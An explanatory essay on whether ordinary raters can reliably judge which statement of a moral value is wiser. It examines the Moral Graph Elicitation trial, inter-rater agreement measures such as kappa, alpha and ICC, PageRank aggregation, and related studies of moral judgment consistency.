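# Can ordinary raters reliably tell which statement of a moral value is wiser?

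## What is a rater asked when judging that one value is wiser than another?

People bring moral and personal questions to AI chatbots, and somebody has to decide what a good answer should take into account. Some researchers have proposed letting the public help decide. People with no special training in ethics or counselling compare two written statements of a value and judge which is wiser, and the majority's answer then guides the model's training. Whether this is a good idea depends largely on whether these raters can tell which statement is wiser.

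In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked Americans what ChatGPT should care about when a parent says that a ten-year-old son refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer, and asks how to make him behave. A language model then turned the replies into short cards. One card, "Inspiring Discipline", lists examples of discipline, role models who embody it, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined action. Another, "Igniting Curiosity", lists moments when a person's eyes light up, signs of genuine interest, and chances to guide someone towards their passions. Both cards are moral articulations, meaning statements of what matters in a situation.

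The rater then reads a short first-person story, also written by a language model. The narrator used to think discipline was the key to success, stuck to routines, and felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of reading that the narrator enjoyed and didn't have to force. The narrator concluded that curiosity can lead to growth in a more enjoyable and lasting way. The rater judges whether this person became wiser and can answer yes, no or not sure.

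This question is harder than it looks because the narrator is apparently an adult pursuing a hobby, while the parent has a child who needs to do homework. One rater might reasonably object that the boy is already very curious, but only about the computer. Another might find the story charming and answer yes.

Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another, for a given person and context, if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other one there. That can happen because the new value clarified what was important about the old one, or because it balanced the old one against other things that matter. If curiosity is wiser than discipline in this sense, then discipline was always for the sake of achievement and growth, and curiosity serves them better. The context for this pair was a lack of motivation, so a rater who says yes isn't making a judgment about a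 child who wants to study but can't sit still. A change of mind doesn't always mean that the new value is wiser. The same study has a card about fostering a healthy family environment, and its participants judged neither that value nor curiosity to be wiser than the other. Someone who moves from one to the other has decided that a different good matters, which Klingefjord and colleagues call a shift in focus.

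Developers want these judgments because they already train models on human comparisons, and the comparisons they have are crude. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), the human part of the training signal (the information used to make a model's outputs more or less likely) usually comes from paid annotators who pick the response they prefer from a pair, with their disagreements resolved only implicitly. So a small group of contractors, instructed by an even smaller group of employees, shapes how a model talks to everyone. Companies have their own reasons to consult more people. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. Its *our approach to the model spec* says that if the company trained models to follow or refuse instructions according to its own view of the social good, it would be "adjudicating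 morality at a very broad level". A simple vote on values would take that burden off the company. But Klingefjord and colleagues think a vote would discard the most useful part of what people know, because people's values improve as they learn, and a vote or an average picks "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". This is why they try to ask about wisdom directly.

### Wiser, preferred, agreed with, useful

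A rater who picks curiosity over discipline may simply like curiosity better. A preference needs no reason, and most training data record preferences. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each contentious prompt "according to their own preference". OpenAI listed as a limitation that participants had judged differences in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. That weighing is a large part of what "wiser" is supposed to mean.

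Asking raters for their reasons comes closer to asking which value is wiser, but it is still a different question. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), the same participants also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. On average, participants favoured a criterion that the answer stick to economics and leave out moral commentary unless asked, and also one that it assess how polygyny affects gender equality. The ratings measure how much people want each, but a judgment of wisdom would have to say how the two concerns fit together, or which can incorporate the other. Hitzig and colleagues state that their data do not describe a single correct answer.

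Agreement is an even weaker test, because it isn't comparative. Most parents would probably agree with both cards. An earlier project used pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's statements, to collect public principles for a chatbot. It produced statements such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". The second illustrates how a statement can get votes because it has too little content to disagree with.

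How useful a value is depends on the goal. If the homework is due tomorrow, discipline may be far more useful tonight, even to a parent who thinks curiosity is the wiser value to raise a child by. Raters in the moral graph study could confuse usefulness with wisdom (a moral graph is a map of values, with arrows from less wise to wiser values based on the judgments of a majority of raters). The story they read recommends curiosity partly because it is more enjoyable and easier to sustain, and Klingefjord and colleagues explain the pair by saying that curiosity gets at the shared good "more effectively". A rater who answers yes may be reporting that curiosity works better. The researchers concede in a footnote that writing the stories to suggest gains in wisdom doesn't guarantee that raters mean "wiser" in the intended sense.

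Most of the available research on lay moral judgment measured preference, agreement or usefulness. These measures are evidence about wisdom only to the extent that they correlate with it, and the homework example shows how easily they can differ from it.

### Three meanings of "reliably"

"Reliably" can mean that raters agree with one another, that the same rater gives the same answer next month, or that the answer is right. The textbook chapter *Reliability in unobtrusive research*, following the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff, calls these reproducibility, stability and accuracy, where accuracy means matching a standard that already exists. A dictionary provides such a standard for spelling, but there is none for judging whether discipline is a wiser value than curiosity, so the question of rightness needs separate treatment. Researchers usually reserve "reliability" for consistency,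 between raters or in one rater over time, and use "validity" for the degree to which a judgment measures what it is meant to measure, which here is wisdom rather than style or popularity.

Raters can be perfectly reliable and still be wrong. Suppose there were an answer key for ten pairs of cards, and three raters always chose the card with the warmer wording. If the warmer card were the wiser one in only six pairs, the raters would agree on all ten and give the same answers a month later, but four of those answers would be wrong. A thousand more raters with the same habit would get the same four wrong. An error that many raters share, and that averaging therefore does not remove, is called a systematic bias.

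*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a version of this problem in the testing of AI agents. If a panel scores an agent on its conversations with simulated users who behave unlike real ones, the panel can agree completely and still measure the wrong thing. The raters of discipline and curiosity are in a similar position, since they all judge the change of values through a story that one language model wrote.

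If each pair has one right answer, agreement between raters limits how accurate they can be, because whenever two raters disagree, exactly one of them is right. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports that two annotators of the same contest picked the same winner in 72.1% of cases. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 14%, if they were wrong every time they agreed, to about 86%, if they were right every time they agreed. Agreement alone cannot narrow that range. Some pairs also may not have one right answer. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, notes that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity in the material, and that high agreement can come from biased or oversimplified instructions.

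### How researchers measure agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer. It flatters them, because two people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each read 100 pairs of values, with a story for each, and answer yes or no to "did this person become wiser?" These numbers are invented.

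| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater A: no | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 30 = 75 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.75. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each rater kept the same overall rate of yes and no answers but ignored the content. A says yes 60% of the time and B 55%, so by chance they would both say yes on 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of the pairs and both say no on 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, for a total of 0.51. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.24 / 0.49, or about 0.49, which is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

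The correction can produce results that look absurd. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had a model rewrite moral dilemmas from Reddit to test how stable the moral verdicts of language models are. Some rewrites changed a trivial detail, for example, and others added a line of guilt from the narrator. Two people then checked 100 of the rewrites to see whether each had changed the feature it was supposed to change. One checker said yes every time and the other said yes 98 times, so they agreed on 98% of the rewrites, but their kappa was 0.00.

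Chance agreement is 1.00 × 0.98 for yes plus 0 × 0.02 for no, which is 0.98. Observed agreement is also 0.98, so kappa is zero despite the high agreement, a result statisticians call the kappa paradox. The checkers may still have read carefully. But the first checker said yes every time, as someone who read nothing could have done, and there are too few noes in the data to tell the two apart. The same problem can arise with stories written to look like gains in wisdom, because raters may say yes to nearly all of them.

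A low kappa can also reflect real disagreement rather than the paradox. In the same validation table, the checkers agreed 75% of the time on whether the rewrite introduced unintended changes, the same rate as in the invented example above, but kappa was −0.04. One checker flagged 19 rewrites and the other flagged 8, and the agreement rate implies that they flagged only one in common. Both thought problems were rare, but they mostly disagreed about which rewrites had them, which matters to anyone hoping to use the flags.

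Some researchers also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa and depends less on how rare an answer is. On one yes-or-no item in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators said yes only 11.8% of the time, and the same answers gave a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846. Raw agreement on that item works out at about 88%. That figure and the share of yes answers are together more useful to a reader than either coefficient alone.

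Cohen's kappa suits two fixed raters who judge every item, but in a crowd, different people usually see different items. Fleiss' kappa allows the raters to differ between items as long as each item gets the same number of ratings. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) sets out alpha, which allows any number of raters and missing answers. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a graded scale, it can treat 3 against 4 as a smaller disagreement than 0 against 4. For the invented table above, alpha is also 0.49.

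For scores on a scale, many researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the items rather than from the raters or noise. If true differences between cards contribute a variance of 1 and each rater's independent noise contributes another 1, the ICC for a single rater is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Averaging four raters cuts the noise variance to a quarter, so the ICC of the average is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. A study can therefore report both a poor figure and a good one for the same data. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.571 for one annotator's grade and an ICC of 0.802 for panel averages.

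Which reliability scores count as good is partly a matter of convention. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) rates an ICC below 0.40 as poor and one of 0.75 or more as excellent, and treats data with an alpha below 0.67 as unfit to draw conclusions from. The 0.802 would be excellent on that scale but only good on another, cited in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. Under a popular set of labels for kappa, values above 0.41 are moderate and values above 0.61 are substantial. Caban argues that these labels have no special authority in AI evaluation and proposes tying the threshold to the stakes, with an alpha of at least 0.80 where scores decide whether a system goes into use.

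If one rater is consistently harsher than the rest, the version of the ICC that measures only consistency will be higher than the version that requires scores to match. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend comparing the two to detect this bias. A bias that every rater shares produces no such gap. In the earlier example, the cards' scores had a variance of 1 from wisdom and 1 from noise. Suppose all the raters also reward polished writing, which is unrelated to wisdom and adds another 1. Because polish differs from card to card, the formula counts it as a real difference between the cards. The single-rater ICC rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the ICC for an average of four raters rises from 0.8 to 0.89, although half of the variance the raters agree on now comes from polish.

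## What happened when 500 Americans judged which values were wiser?

The judgments about discipline and curiosity come from a 2023 trial of Moral Graph Elicitation, a procedure that Klingefjord and colleagues developed with a grant from OpenAI. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and matched the sample to the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT: the parent's question about homework, a question from a Christian girl considering an abortion about what she should do, or a question about what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, a short time for an interview about their own values and several judgments about other people's.

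### From a conversation to a card

A participant starts by telling a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. The chatbot then tries to find out what the participant pays attention to when making that kind of choice. It can ask about a similar choice, the good that a rule is meant to protect, a personal story, or someone the participant admires. Klingefjord and colleagues count only what a person cherishes as part of a value and leave out merely practical considerations. If you are choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend, for example, you may cherish the intimacy of a quiet place, while the restaurant's being open is only a practical matter. They also hope this method gets past slogans, which they think people disagree about more than the values underneath. By their count, 97% of participants ended up with a values card.

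The paper's one full transcript shows how much the chatbot adds. A participant answered the abortion question by saying that life is sacred and that the girl would be committing murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal story, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She said that her faith had since matured, and that she now thought more about how others would feel and looked to the Bible for guidance. GPT-4 turned this into a card called "Religious Adherence", which tells ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, neither of which she had mentioned.

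One participant objected that the card should apply only to Christians, since she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot replied that the card would guide only ChatGPT's conversations with her. This was wrong, because the project was meant to produce guidance for one model that everybody would use. She then accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians". A single transcript can't show how often this happened, but it suggests that some participants approved cards they would have rejected had they understood how the researchers planned to use them.

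Many cards have nearly the same meaning, so the software merges duplicates. For each new card, it searches for existing cards with a similar meaning, and a language model judges whether people following either card would pay attention to the same things. If so, the participant sees the existing card instead and says how well it fits. In a later check, 95% of participants felt the merged card represented them well. The merging left 85 distinct values, about one for every six participants.

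### From a story to an arrow

GPT-4 also decides which cards to compare. It groups cards that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of one another, then answers questions about what both values in a pair were really about, what has become clear about the first one, and how each item on the first card would change. Its answers for discipline and curiosity became the astronomy story. So GPT-4 came up with the idea that the two values serve the same good, but the story presents it to the rater as something the narrator learned from experience.

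Each participant judges three stories that the software picks for their similarity to the participant's own value. Each comparison belongs to a context, such as giving advice to someone in distress. If most answers are yes, the comparison produces an arrow for that context.

The three researchers belong to the Meaning Alignment Institute, whose earlier account, *OpenAI x DFT* (October 2023), describes stricter rules. Raters had four possible answers, where the later paper has three: the narrator had become wiser, had become less wise, or had moved to a parallel concern, or the rater was unsure. The researchers dropped a pair if a substantial minority thought the arrow should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered. They had enough votes to consider 71 pairs and dropped two of them for the first reason. The later paper reports 100 arrows in the finished graph.

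The 500 people judged at most three stories each, for a maximum of 1,500 judgments. Across 100 arrows, that averages no more than 15 judgments per arrow, and with 15 judgments, eight people are a majority.

### How PageRank picks a winner

Klingefjord and colleagues choose the best values for a context using PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders invented to rank web pages. A page scores well if high-scoring pages link to it. Here, cards replace pages and arrows replace links.

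In the actual graph, participants thought it wiser to help users find mentors or explore their options than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints. They thought it wiser still to help users think critically about those viewpoints. Call these three values List, Explore and Critique, and suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people voted Explore wiser than List but only two voted Critique wiser than Explore. If we only count votes, Explore wins ten to two.

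For PageRank, imagine someone wandering from card to card. On 85% of moves the wanderer follows an arrow, and on the other 15% jumps to a card at random. No arrow leads out of Critique, so from there the wanderer always jumps at random. A card's score is the share of time that the wanderer spends on it:

List = 0.05 + 0.85 × Critique / 3

Explore = List + 0.85 × List

Critique = List + 0.85 × Explore

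List gets only random arrivals, which every card receives equally. Explore also gets the traffic that follows the arrow from List, and Critique also gets the traffic that follows the arrow from Explore. Since the three scores must add up to 1, List gets 0.18, Explore 0.34 and Critique 0.47. Critique has the highest score, although only two people voted for it.

*Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the August 2023 post in which the Meaning Alignment Institute proposed the procedure, defends this kind of result with an example. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks Carla's is wiser still. Alice has in effect said that Betty is wise about this matter, so it seems reasonable to count Alice as supporting Carla's value too.

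I doubt that most Alices would agree without seeing Carla's card.

She voted on one card, and she might well reject the next card up. Klingefjord and colleagues say more research is needed, and that their data support the assumption for at least one step. A chain of four or five cards could end in a value that few people at the bottom would ever choose. To some extent the institute wants this. In the same post, it proposes a setting for how far up the chain to go, and hopes for a model wiser than the one most users would vote for themselves.

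PageRank also gives the last few voters in a chain a lot of power. If we reverse only the arrow between Explore and Critique, Critique's score drops from 0.47 to 0.21, the same as List's. In the invented example, two people would have decided this, and they may have seen something the other ten missed or been misled by a good story.

### Does expertise rise without anyone choosing the experts?

Klingefjord and colleagues think this power is worth having. The usual way to keep a vote from settling on average opinion is to choose experts in advance, but somebody has to decide who counts as an expert, and people whose expertise nobody has recognised yet get left out. With a moral graph, people who know a situation well submit their values like everyone else. If others judge those values wiser than their own, those values gain arrows and rank higher.

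The researchers tested this on the abortion question, where they counted women who had considered having an abortion as experts. A language model found 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered one. These conversations produced 20 distinct values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in about 13 of the conversations (22%). As the researchers added more of the participants' judgments to the graph, Informed Autonomy rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under a count of direct votes.

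This is the paper's most interesting result, and it fits the theory's prediction, but it concerns only one value. The abstract claims that expert values "often" rise to the top, but the paper doesn't trace the other 19 values, which came from about 47 of the 60 conversations. The result could also be luck. If a third of the 85 cards belonged to the abortion question, a card picked at random would finish in the top three about one time in nine. Or GPT-4 may have written better stories for autonomy than for competing values. A more convincing test would define the experts in advance on several topics, follow all of their values, and compare them with the values of people who had no experience of the situation.

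### What the participants thought of it

In the survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% had gained respect for the other participants. A language model rated how ideological each participant's opening message was, and these ratings were unrelated to how well participants felt the final values expressed what they cared about. But nearly everyone was satisfied, so there was little variation for ideology to explain.

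For comparison, the researchers ran two deliberations on pol.is with 300 Americans each. One repeated the earlier project that had produced "The AI should be fun", and the other used the abortion question. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every survey question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy. This is decent evidence that people would rather have a conversation about their values than vote on a stream of short statements. We can't tell which process found better values, because nobody compared the quality of the results. The chatbot also thanks participants repeatedly and gives them a tidy version of their own thoughts, which probably makes them more satisfied regardless of the graph's quality.

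The most quoted figure is that 89% found the outcome fair, but it isn't clear what these people agreed to. According to the main text, participants saw their own value placed between one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that its position was fair. According to an appendix, 89% of the people whose value had lost endorsed the winning value over their own. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by a larger group that includes all three researchers, reports that 89% found both the process and the output fair.

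Only the appendix version would be direct evidence about wisdom, because someone can accept a position as fair without thinking that the card above is wiser. It would also help to know how many participants would have called a random position fair, since the 89% would mean much less if that figure were 80%.

### Could the stories have produced the arrows on their own?

GPT-4 wrote every story to make the move from one value to another look like a gain in wisdom. It would have been easy to write the opposite story, in which someone moves from curiosity to discipline. The narrator might follow every passing interest, start a dozen projects and finish none. Then a friend suggests half an hour of piano practice a day. A year later the narrator can play the music that had seemed so exciting at the start, and decides that curiosity had needed discipline all along.

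Raters who judge the values should approve of one of these stories much more often than the other, while raters who mostly judge whether a story is convincing will approve of both. The obvious control is to give half the raters the reversed story, but the paper doesn't report one. It also reports no kappa, alpha or other agreement coefficient, so a reader can't tell whether a typical arrow had eight supporters out of 15 or all 15. The institute released data from the trial, so other researchers may be able to work some of this out.

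A general tendency to say yes would be enough to fill the graph with arrows. Suppose each rater finds 70% of GPT-4's stories convincing, whatever values they contain. With 15 independent raters per story, a majority would approve 95% of the stories. Even if each rater approved only 60%, a majority would approve 79%. The stricter rules in the October 2023 report would have removed some of these arrows, but the rest would still point whichever way GPT-4 had written the story.

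Raters disputed the direction of only two pairs out of 71, but this is weak evidence against this worry, because a rater who has just read a sympathetic account of someone becoming wiser has little reason to answer that the person became less wise. Doubt would more likely show up as "not sure" or as a parallel concern, and the report gives no count of the pairs the researchers dropped for scattered answers.

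Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the graph, and that more work is needed to learn how far a convincing story can sway people. They would eventually like to replace the generated stories with real ones from participants' conversations. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) has since added to the worry about persuasion by reporting such an effect in its title. The Meaning Alignment Institute had already described the problem in 2023, when it discussed letting a superintelligent AI add arrows for humans to check. This would work only if the AI could not produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary changes of value. The same condition applies to GPT-4, and reversing the stories would test whether the model meets it.

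### Values from other questions

Before judging the stories, participants also chose which of six cards would be wise for ChatGPT to consider in the scenario they had picked. Some cards came from people who had discussed that scenario and others from people who had discussed a different one. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise, since a card written about abortion seems just as useful to a parent.

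That may be right, as many of the cards are about things like clarity or support that matter in almost any difficult conversation. But people who ticked cards without reading them would also produce two equal percentages. The way the software chose cards made equal percentages more likely too. It started with popular and recent cards and showed each participant the six closest in meaning to their own value, so cards that obviously belonged to a different question were less likely to appear. A few deliberately unsuitable cards would have helped. If participants advising a frightened girl had rejected a card about factual detail on weapons, their approval of the other cards would mean more.

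### What one loop proves

If raters found B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C, the arrows would form a loop and none of the three would be wisest. The graph contained one small loop, which the researchers ignored when they calculated the winners. They take the near absence of loops as a sign that the graph participants built is coherent.

In so sparse a graph, though, there would be few small loops even if the arrows were random. With 85 cards there are 3,570 possible pairs, and 100 arrows cover 2.8% of them. If each arrow points either way with equal probability, the chance of finding an arrow from one given card to another is 1.4%. There are 197,540 possible loops of three cards, so the expected number of them is

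197,540 × 0.014³ ≈ 0.54

The same calculation for loops of four gives about 0.47, so coin flips would produce about one small loop on average, which is what the researchers found. Longer loops would add two or three more, though they tend to cluster in a few graphs.

If all the arrows stayed within the three scenarios and divided evenly between them, random directions would give between two and three small loops on average, and one or none about a quarter of the time. This estimate is rough, because GPT-4 didn't pair the cards at random, but it would make a single loop weak evidence of coherence. GPT-4 may also have written the stories from a consistent ranking of its own, in which case raters who said yes to everything would have reproduced that ranking with no loops. The researchers also didn't draw arrows where they would create loops, according to the October 2023 report.

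### The limits the researchers name, and what came next

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. All participants were American, and the researchers don't know how the process would work in countries such as Nigeria or China. They asked participants what they would consider if they were answering a question themselves, but the best values for a chatbot may differ from those for a human adviser. The graph also can't contain more wisdom than people have. Some disputes are about who wins and who loses, and there may be no wiser value that settles them. The researchers expect such disputes to appear as loops in the graph and suggest handling them with separate models or an ordinary vote.

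They also hadn't trained a model. The paper's closest substitute is a conversation about a child who doesn't want to take his Ritalin, in which one of the researchers played the parent and GPT-4 looked up winning cards before each reply. They wrote that they were training a model on a new, larger moral graph and would soon know whether users preferred it. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset, an evaluation by crowd workers and an academic paper within four to six months. The final report on the grant contains no results and refers readers to the institute's newsletter.

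The Meaning Alignment Institute released a model in 2024. According to its *WiseLLama-8B* page, the developers trained a small open model from Meta on synthetic conversations. To create them, they used a series of prompts that had a language model work out what deserved attention in a user's situation and then write a reply that took it into account. The resulting model marks which parts of its answers reflect which values, in a format borrowed from the values cards. Because the training data did not come from the judgments of the 500 Americans, and the page states that no paper accompanies the model, the release doesn't show whether those judgments make a model wiser.

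Since then the Meaning Alignment Institute has moved towards theory and institutions. Edelman and colleagues present the moral graph as one example of a "thick" model of value, one that records why people value something and how their values fit together. They retell the 2023 trial without adding new data, describe the general approach as still mostly theoretical, and say it is an open question whether Moral Graph Elicitation can scale to larger and more diverse populations. The institute's *Model Integrity and Character*, from February 2026, also contains no new moral graph. It praises the AI company Anthropic for describing honesty in its Claude models through seven specific components, which resemble the lists on values cards, but adds that Anthropic's document still has no formal account of how values relate to one another or how to revise them.

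Some of the sharpest criticism came from readers online. One reader replied to *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, the researchers' forum post about the study, to ask whether they had data on how sensible changes to the process affect the results. The same reader later warned against letting an AI propose changes to the graph in a loop that optimises for human approval. In another thread, *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al*, a commenter who broadly favoured the institute's approach objected that a moral graph seems to record whatever values people already have, and asked what happens if those values are wrong and people can't recognise it. The researchers would presumably draw on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who argued that people can recognise a change of values as a gain without appealing to any ultimate standard.

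## Do raters agree with one another, and with themselves?

The 2023 trial reported no agreement coefficient, so evidence on how consistently people judge moral questions has to come from other studies. One of the most useful is *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026), which tested whether language models treat people less fairly when the models must work out a person's race and gender from a puzzle. For that test, three annotators independently judged 100 everyday dilemmas.

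In one dilemma, a teacher sees a colleague, who is also a close friend, bullying students. The teacher can stay silent or report it. Each annotator chose an option from the text alone, then read the consequences of each option and chose again. Each also judged which option would be better for the person described (here the bullying friend), ethics aside, and whether the text portrayed that person positively, negatively or neutrally.

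| What the annotators judged | Raw agreement between pairs | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which option to choose, before reading the consequences | 65–68% | 0.32 |
| Which option to choose, after reading them | 66–69% | 0.36 |
| How the text casts the person | 83–89% | 0.71 |
| Which option is better for the person | 94–98% | 0.92 |

The pairwise figures imply that all three annotators chose the same option in 49 of the 100 dilemmas before reading the consequences and in 52 afterwards. If they had chosen at random, all three would have agreed in about 25. All three agreed on what was better for the person in 94.

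Carelessness can't explain the gap, since the same people read the same texts. The annotators could see that the friend is better off if the teacher keeps quiet, but they often disagreed about how much a person's interests should count against everything else at stake. Missing information doesn't seem to have been the main problem either, because reading the consequences barely raised agreement.

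I would still not rely too heavily on three annotators. Some of their disagreement may also have come from interpreting the question differently, because the instructions explained what "better for the person" meant but left each annotator to decide what made an option the right one. *ABHBench* (2026) shows how a definition can help. Its authors scored 63 options in dilemmas about humans and androids for harmlessness, obedience and self-preservation, with a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.80 on each. Two of them disagreed about whether an android is disobedient if it flees a violent owner who has given no order, until they adopted a rule that only explicit commands and clear legal norms count. A rule like this doesn't settle whether the android's safety should matter more than obedience.

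Even recognising which value is at stake can be difficult. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), human raters reached a kappa of 0.90 on how far a text involved care or harm, but only 0.66 on authority, and lower still on equality, loyalty and purity. Two raters may therefore disagree about how far a card involves loyalty before they compare it with another card.

Raters have to weigh values to judge which is wiser, so I would expect agreement closer to 0.3 than to 0.9 if they saw only the two cards. In the moral graph trial, though, they read a story in which the narrator had already weighed the values, which could raise agreement without improving their judgment.

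### Larger groups and preference data

Agreement was lower still in *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (2026), for which 185 Indonesians answered 1,834 dilemmas about the five principles of their country's state ideology. Five people answered each dilemma, and Fleiss' kappa was between 0.17 and 0.19, lowest for dilemmas about national unity. Raters agreed more in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), where three people compared each of 400 pairs of replies in dementia care. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52 and their alpha 0.59, perhaps because people mostly agree on what a reply to a confused patient is meant to do.

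Agreement is often low on other kinds of questions too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports human agreement on 100 texts from each of 14 published studies, and in half of them alpha was below 0.4. Identifying moral rhetoric was in the better half, with an alpha of 0.46 and 85% raw agreement. Judging how persuasive an argument is seems to be harder. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people who compared the same pair of arguments agreed only 56% of the time, for an alpha of 0.118. So if raters in the moral graph trial were really judging how convincing each story was, that would also have been hard to agree on.

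There is much less evidence about agreement in the data that developers use to train their models. *TaP* (2025) reports almost 80% raw agreement between people on 300 pairs of general-purpose replies, and compares this with a range of 60–75%. These are mostly not moral questions, and two people choosing at random between two replies would agree about 50% of the time. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their annotators were or how they trained them after 2022. HelpSteer2, an open dataset, at first included only the mean of five annotators' scores, which hides their disagreements. Its makers added the individual scores later. Agreement between people can be calculated only if more than one person judges the same prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a dataset in which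 at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and calls it the first preference dataset with this kind of overlap.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the way researchers ask. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that annotators can share the same values and still differ over what a word like "helpful" means. They may also judge a reply with both strengths and weaknesses by whichever aspect stands out. Both problems apply to "wiser", which is at least as abstract as "helpful". The paper recommends letting people answer "unsure" and tracking how often they do, since a forced choice can record a preference the annotator doesn't have. The moral graph trial did offer "not sure", but its paper doesn't say how many people chose it for each story.

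### Do people agree less about unusual advice?

Wise advice is sometimes advice that hardly anyone would think of. If raters disagree most about unusual advice, they may have particular trouble recognising when it is wise.

In *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models*, Liu, Yen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write messages for eight situations, such as haggling over a vase or confronting a husband who stays out late. Some messages followed ordinary advice. Others included advice GPT-4 gave when asked for something "unorthodox but potentially helpful". For the vase, this was to offer the seller publicity on social media in exchange for a discount. In the UK, 652 people scored messages from 0 to 10 for how well they would serve the speaker's goal, not for morality. Each message received about 20 scores.

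Liu and colleagues estimated how closely the scores from one half of the raters matched those from the other half, then adjusted the result for the full number of raters. The resulting reliability averaged 0.47 for messages that used only ordinary advice and 0.12 for messages with unorthodox advice.

Three of the eight situations account for nearly all of that drop. Their estimates for unorthodox advice were negative and very uncertain (one was −0.79, give or take 0.83). In the other five situations, the average was only slightly lower for unorthodox advice (0.54) than for ordinary advice (0.58).

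The figure also misses any agreement about the unorthodox advice itself, because each situation had only one piece of it and the 12 messages that used it were all variations on one idea. If every rater thought the idea was terrible and gave all 12 messages a 2, they would agree completely about the advice, but a reliability coefficient could not reflect this because the messages' scores would not differ. On average, people did rate messages with the social media offer lower (5.56) than messages without it (6.20).

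So the study offers only weak evidence that people agree less about unusual advice. If they do, that affects how developers should filter their data. The Meaning Alignment Institute said in its earlier account of the trial that it dropped pairs of values when the answers were too scattered. This is a sensible way to remove nonsense, but it would also tend to remove a wise value that most raters had never considered.

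### The same rater on another day

People also disagree with themselves. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session repeated the same six pairs of patients, with the details in a different order. In the larger of two studies, which analyzed answers from 52 people, participants went against their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on the three easy pairs, but 12–14% of the time on the three divisive pairs. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. The abstract gives a range of 10–18% across both studies for answers that went against the participant's usual choice.

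In one divisive pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited 5 years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years, had waited 3 and had no dependents. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time. I estimate from the published mean and spread of stability that two answers from the same person would conflict about 19% of the time, compared with about half the time for two answers from different people. So although people sometimes change their answers, most of the disagreement on this pair comes from people who hold different views fairly consistently.

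One comparison by Boerstler and colleagues makes people look less consistent than they are. The researchers trained statistical models on people's answers and compared the models' predictions. Models of the same person, each trained on a different session, agreed on 80% of possible pairs. Models of different people, each trained on all of a person's sessions, agreed on 73%, so people seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with others. But the single-session models had only about 60 answers each to learn from. When the researchers simulated a person who followed one fixed rule, those models still agreed only 89% of the time.

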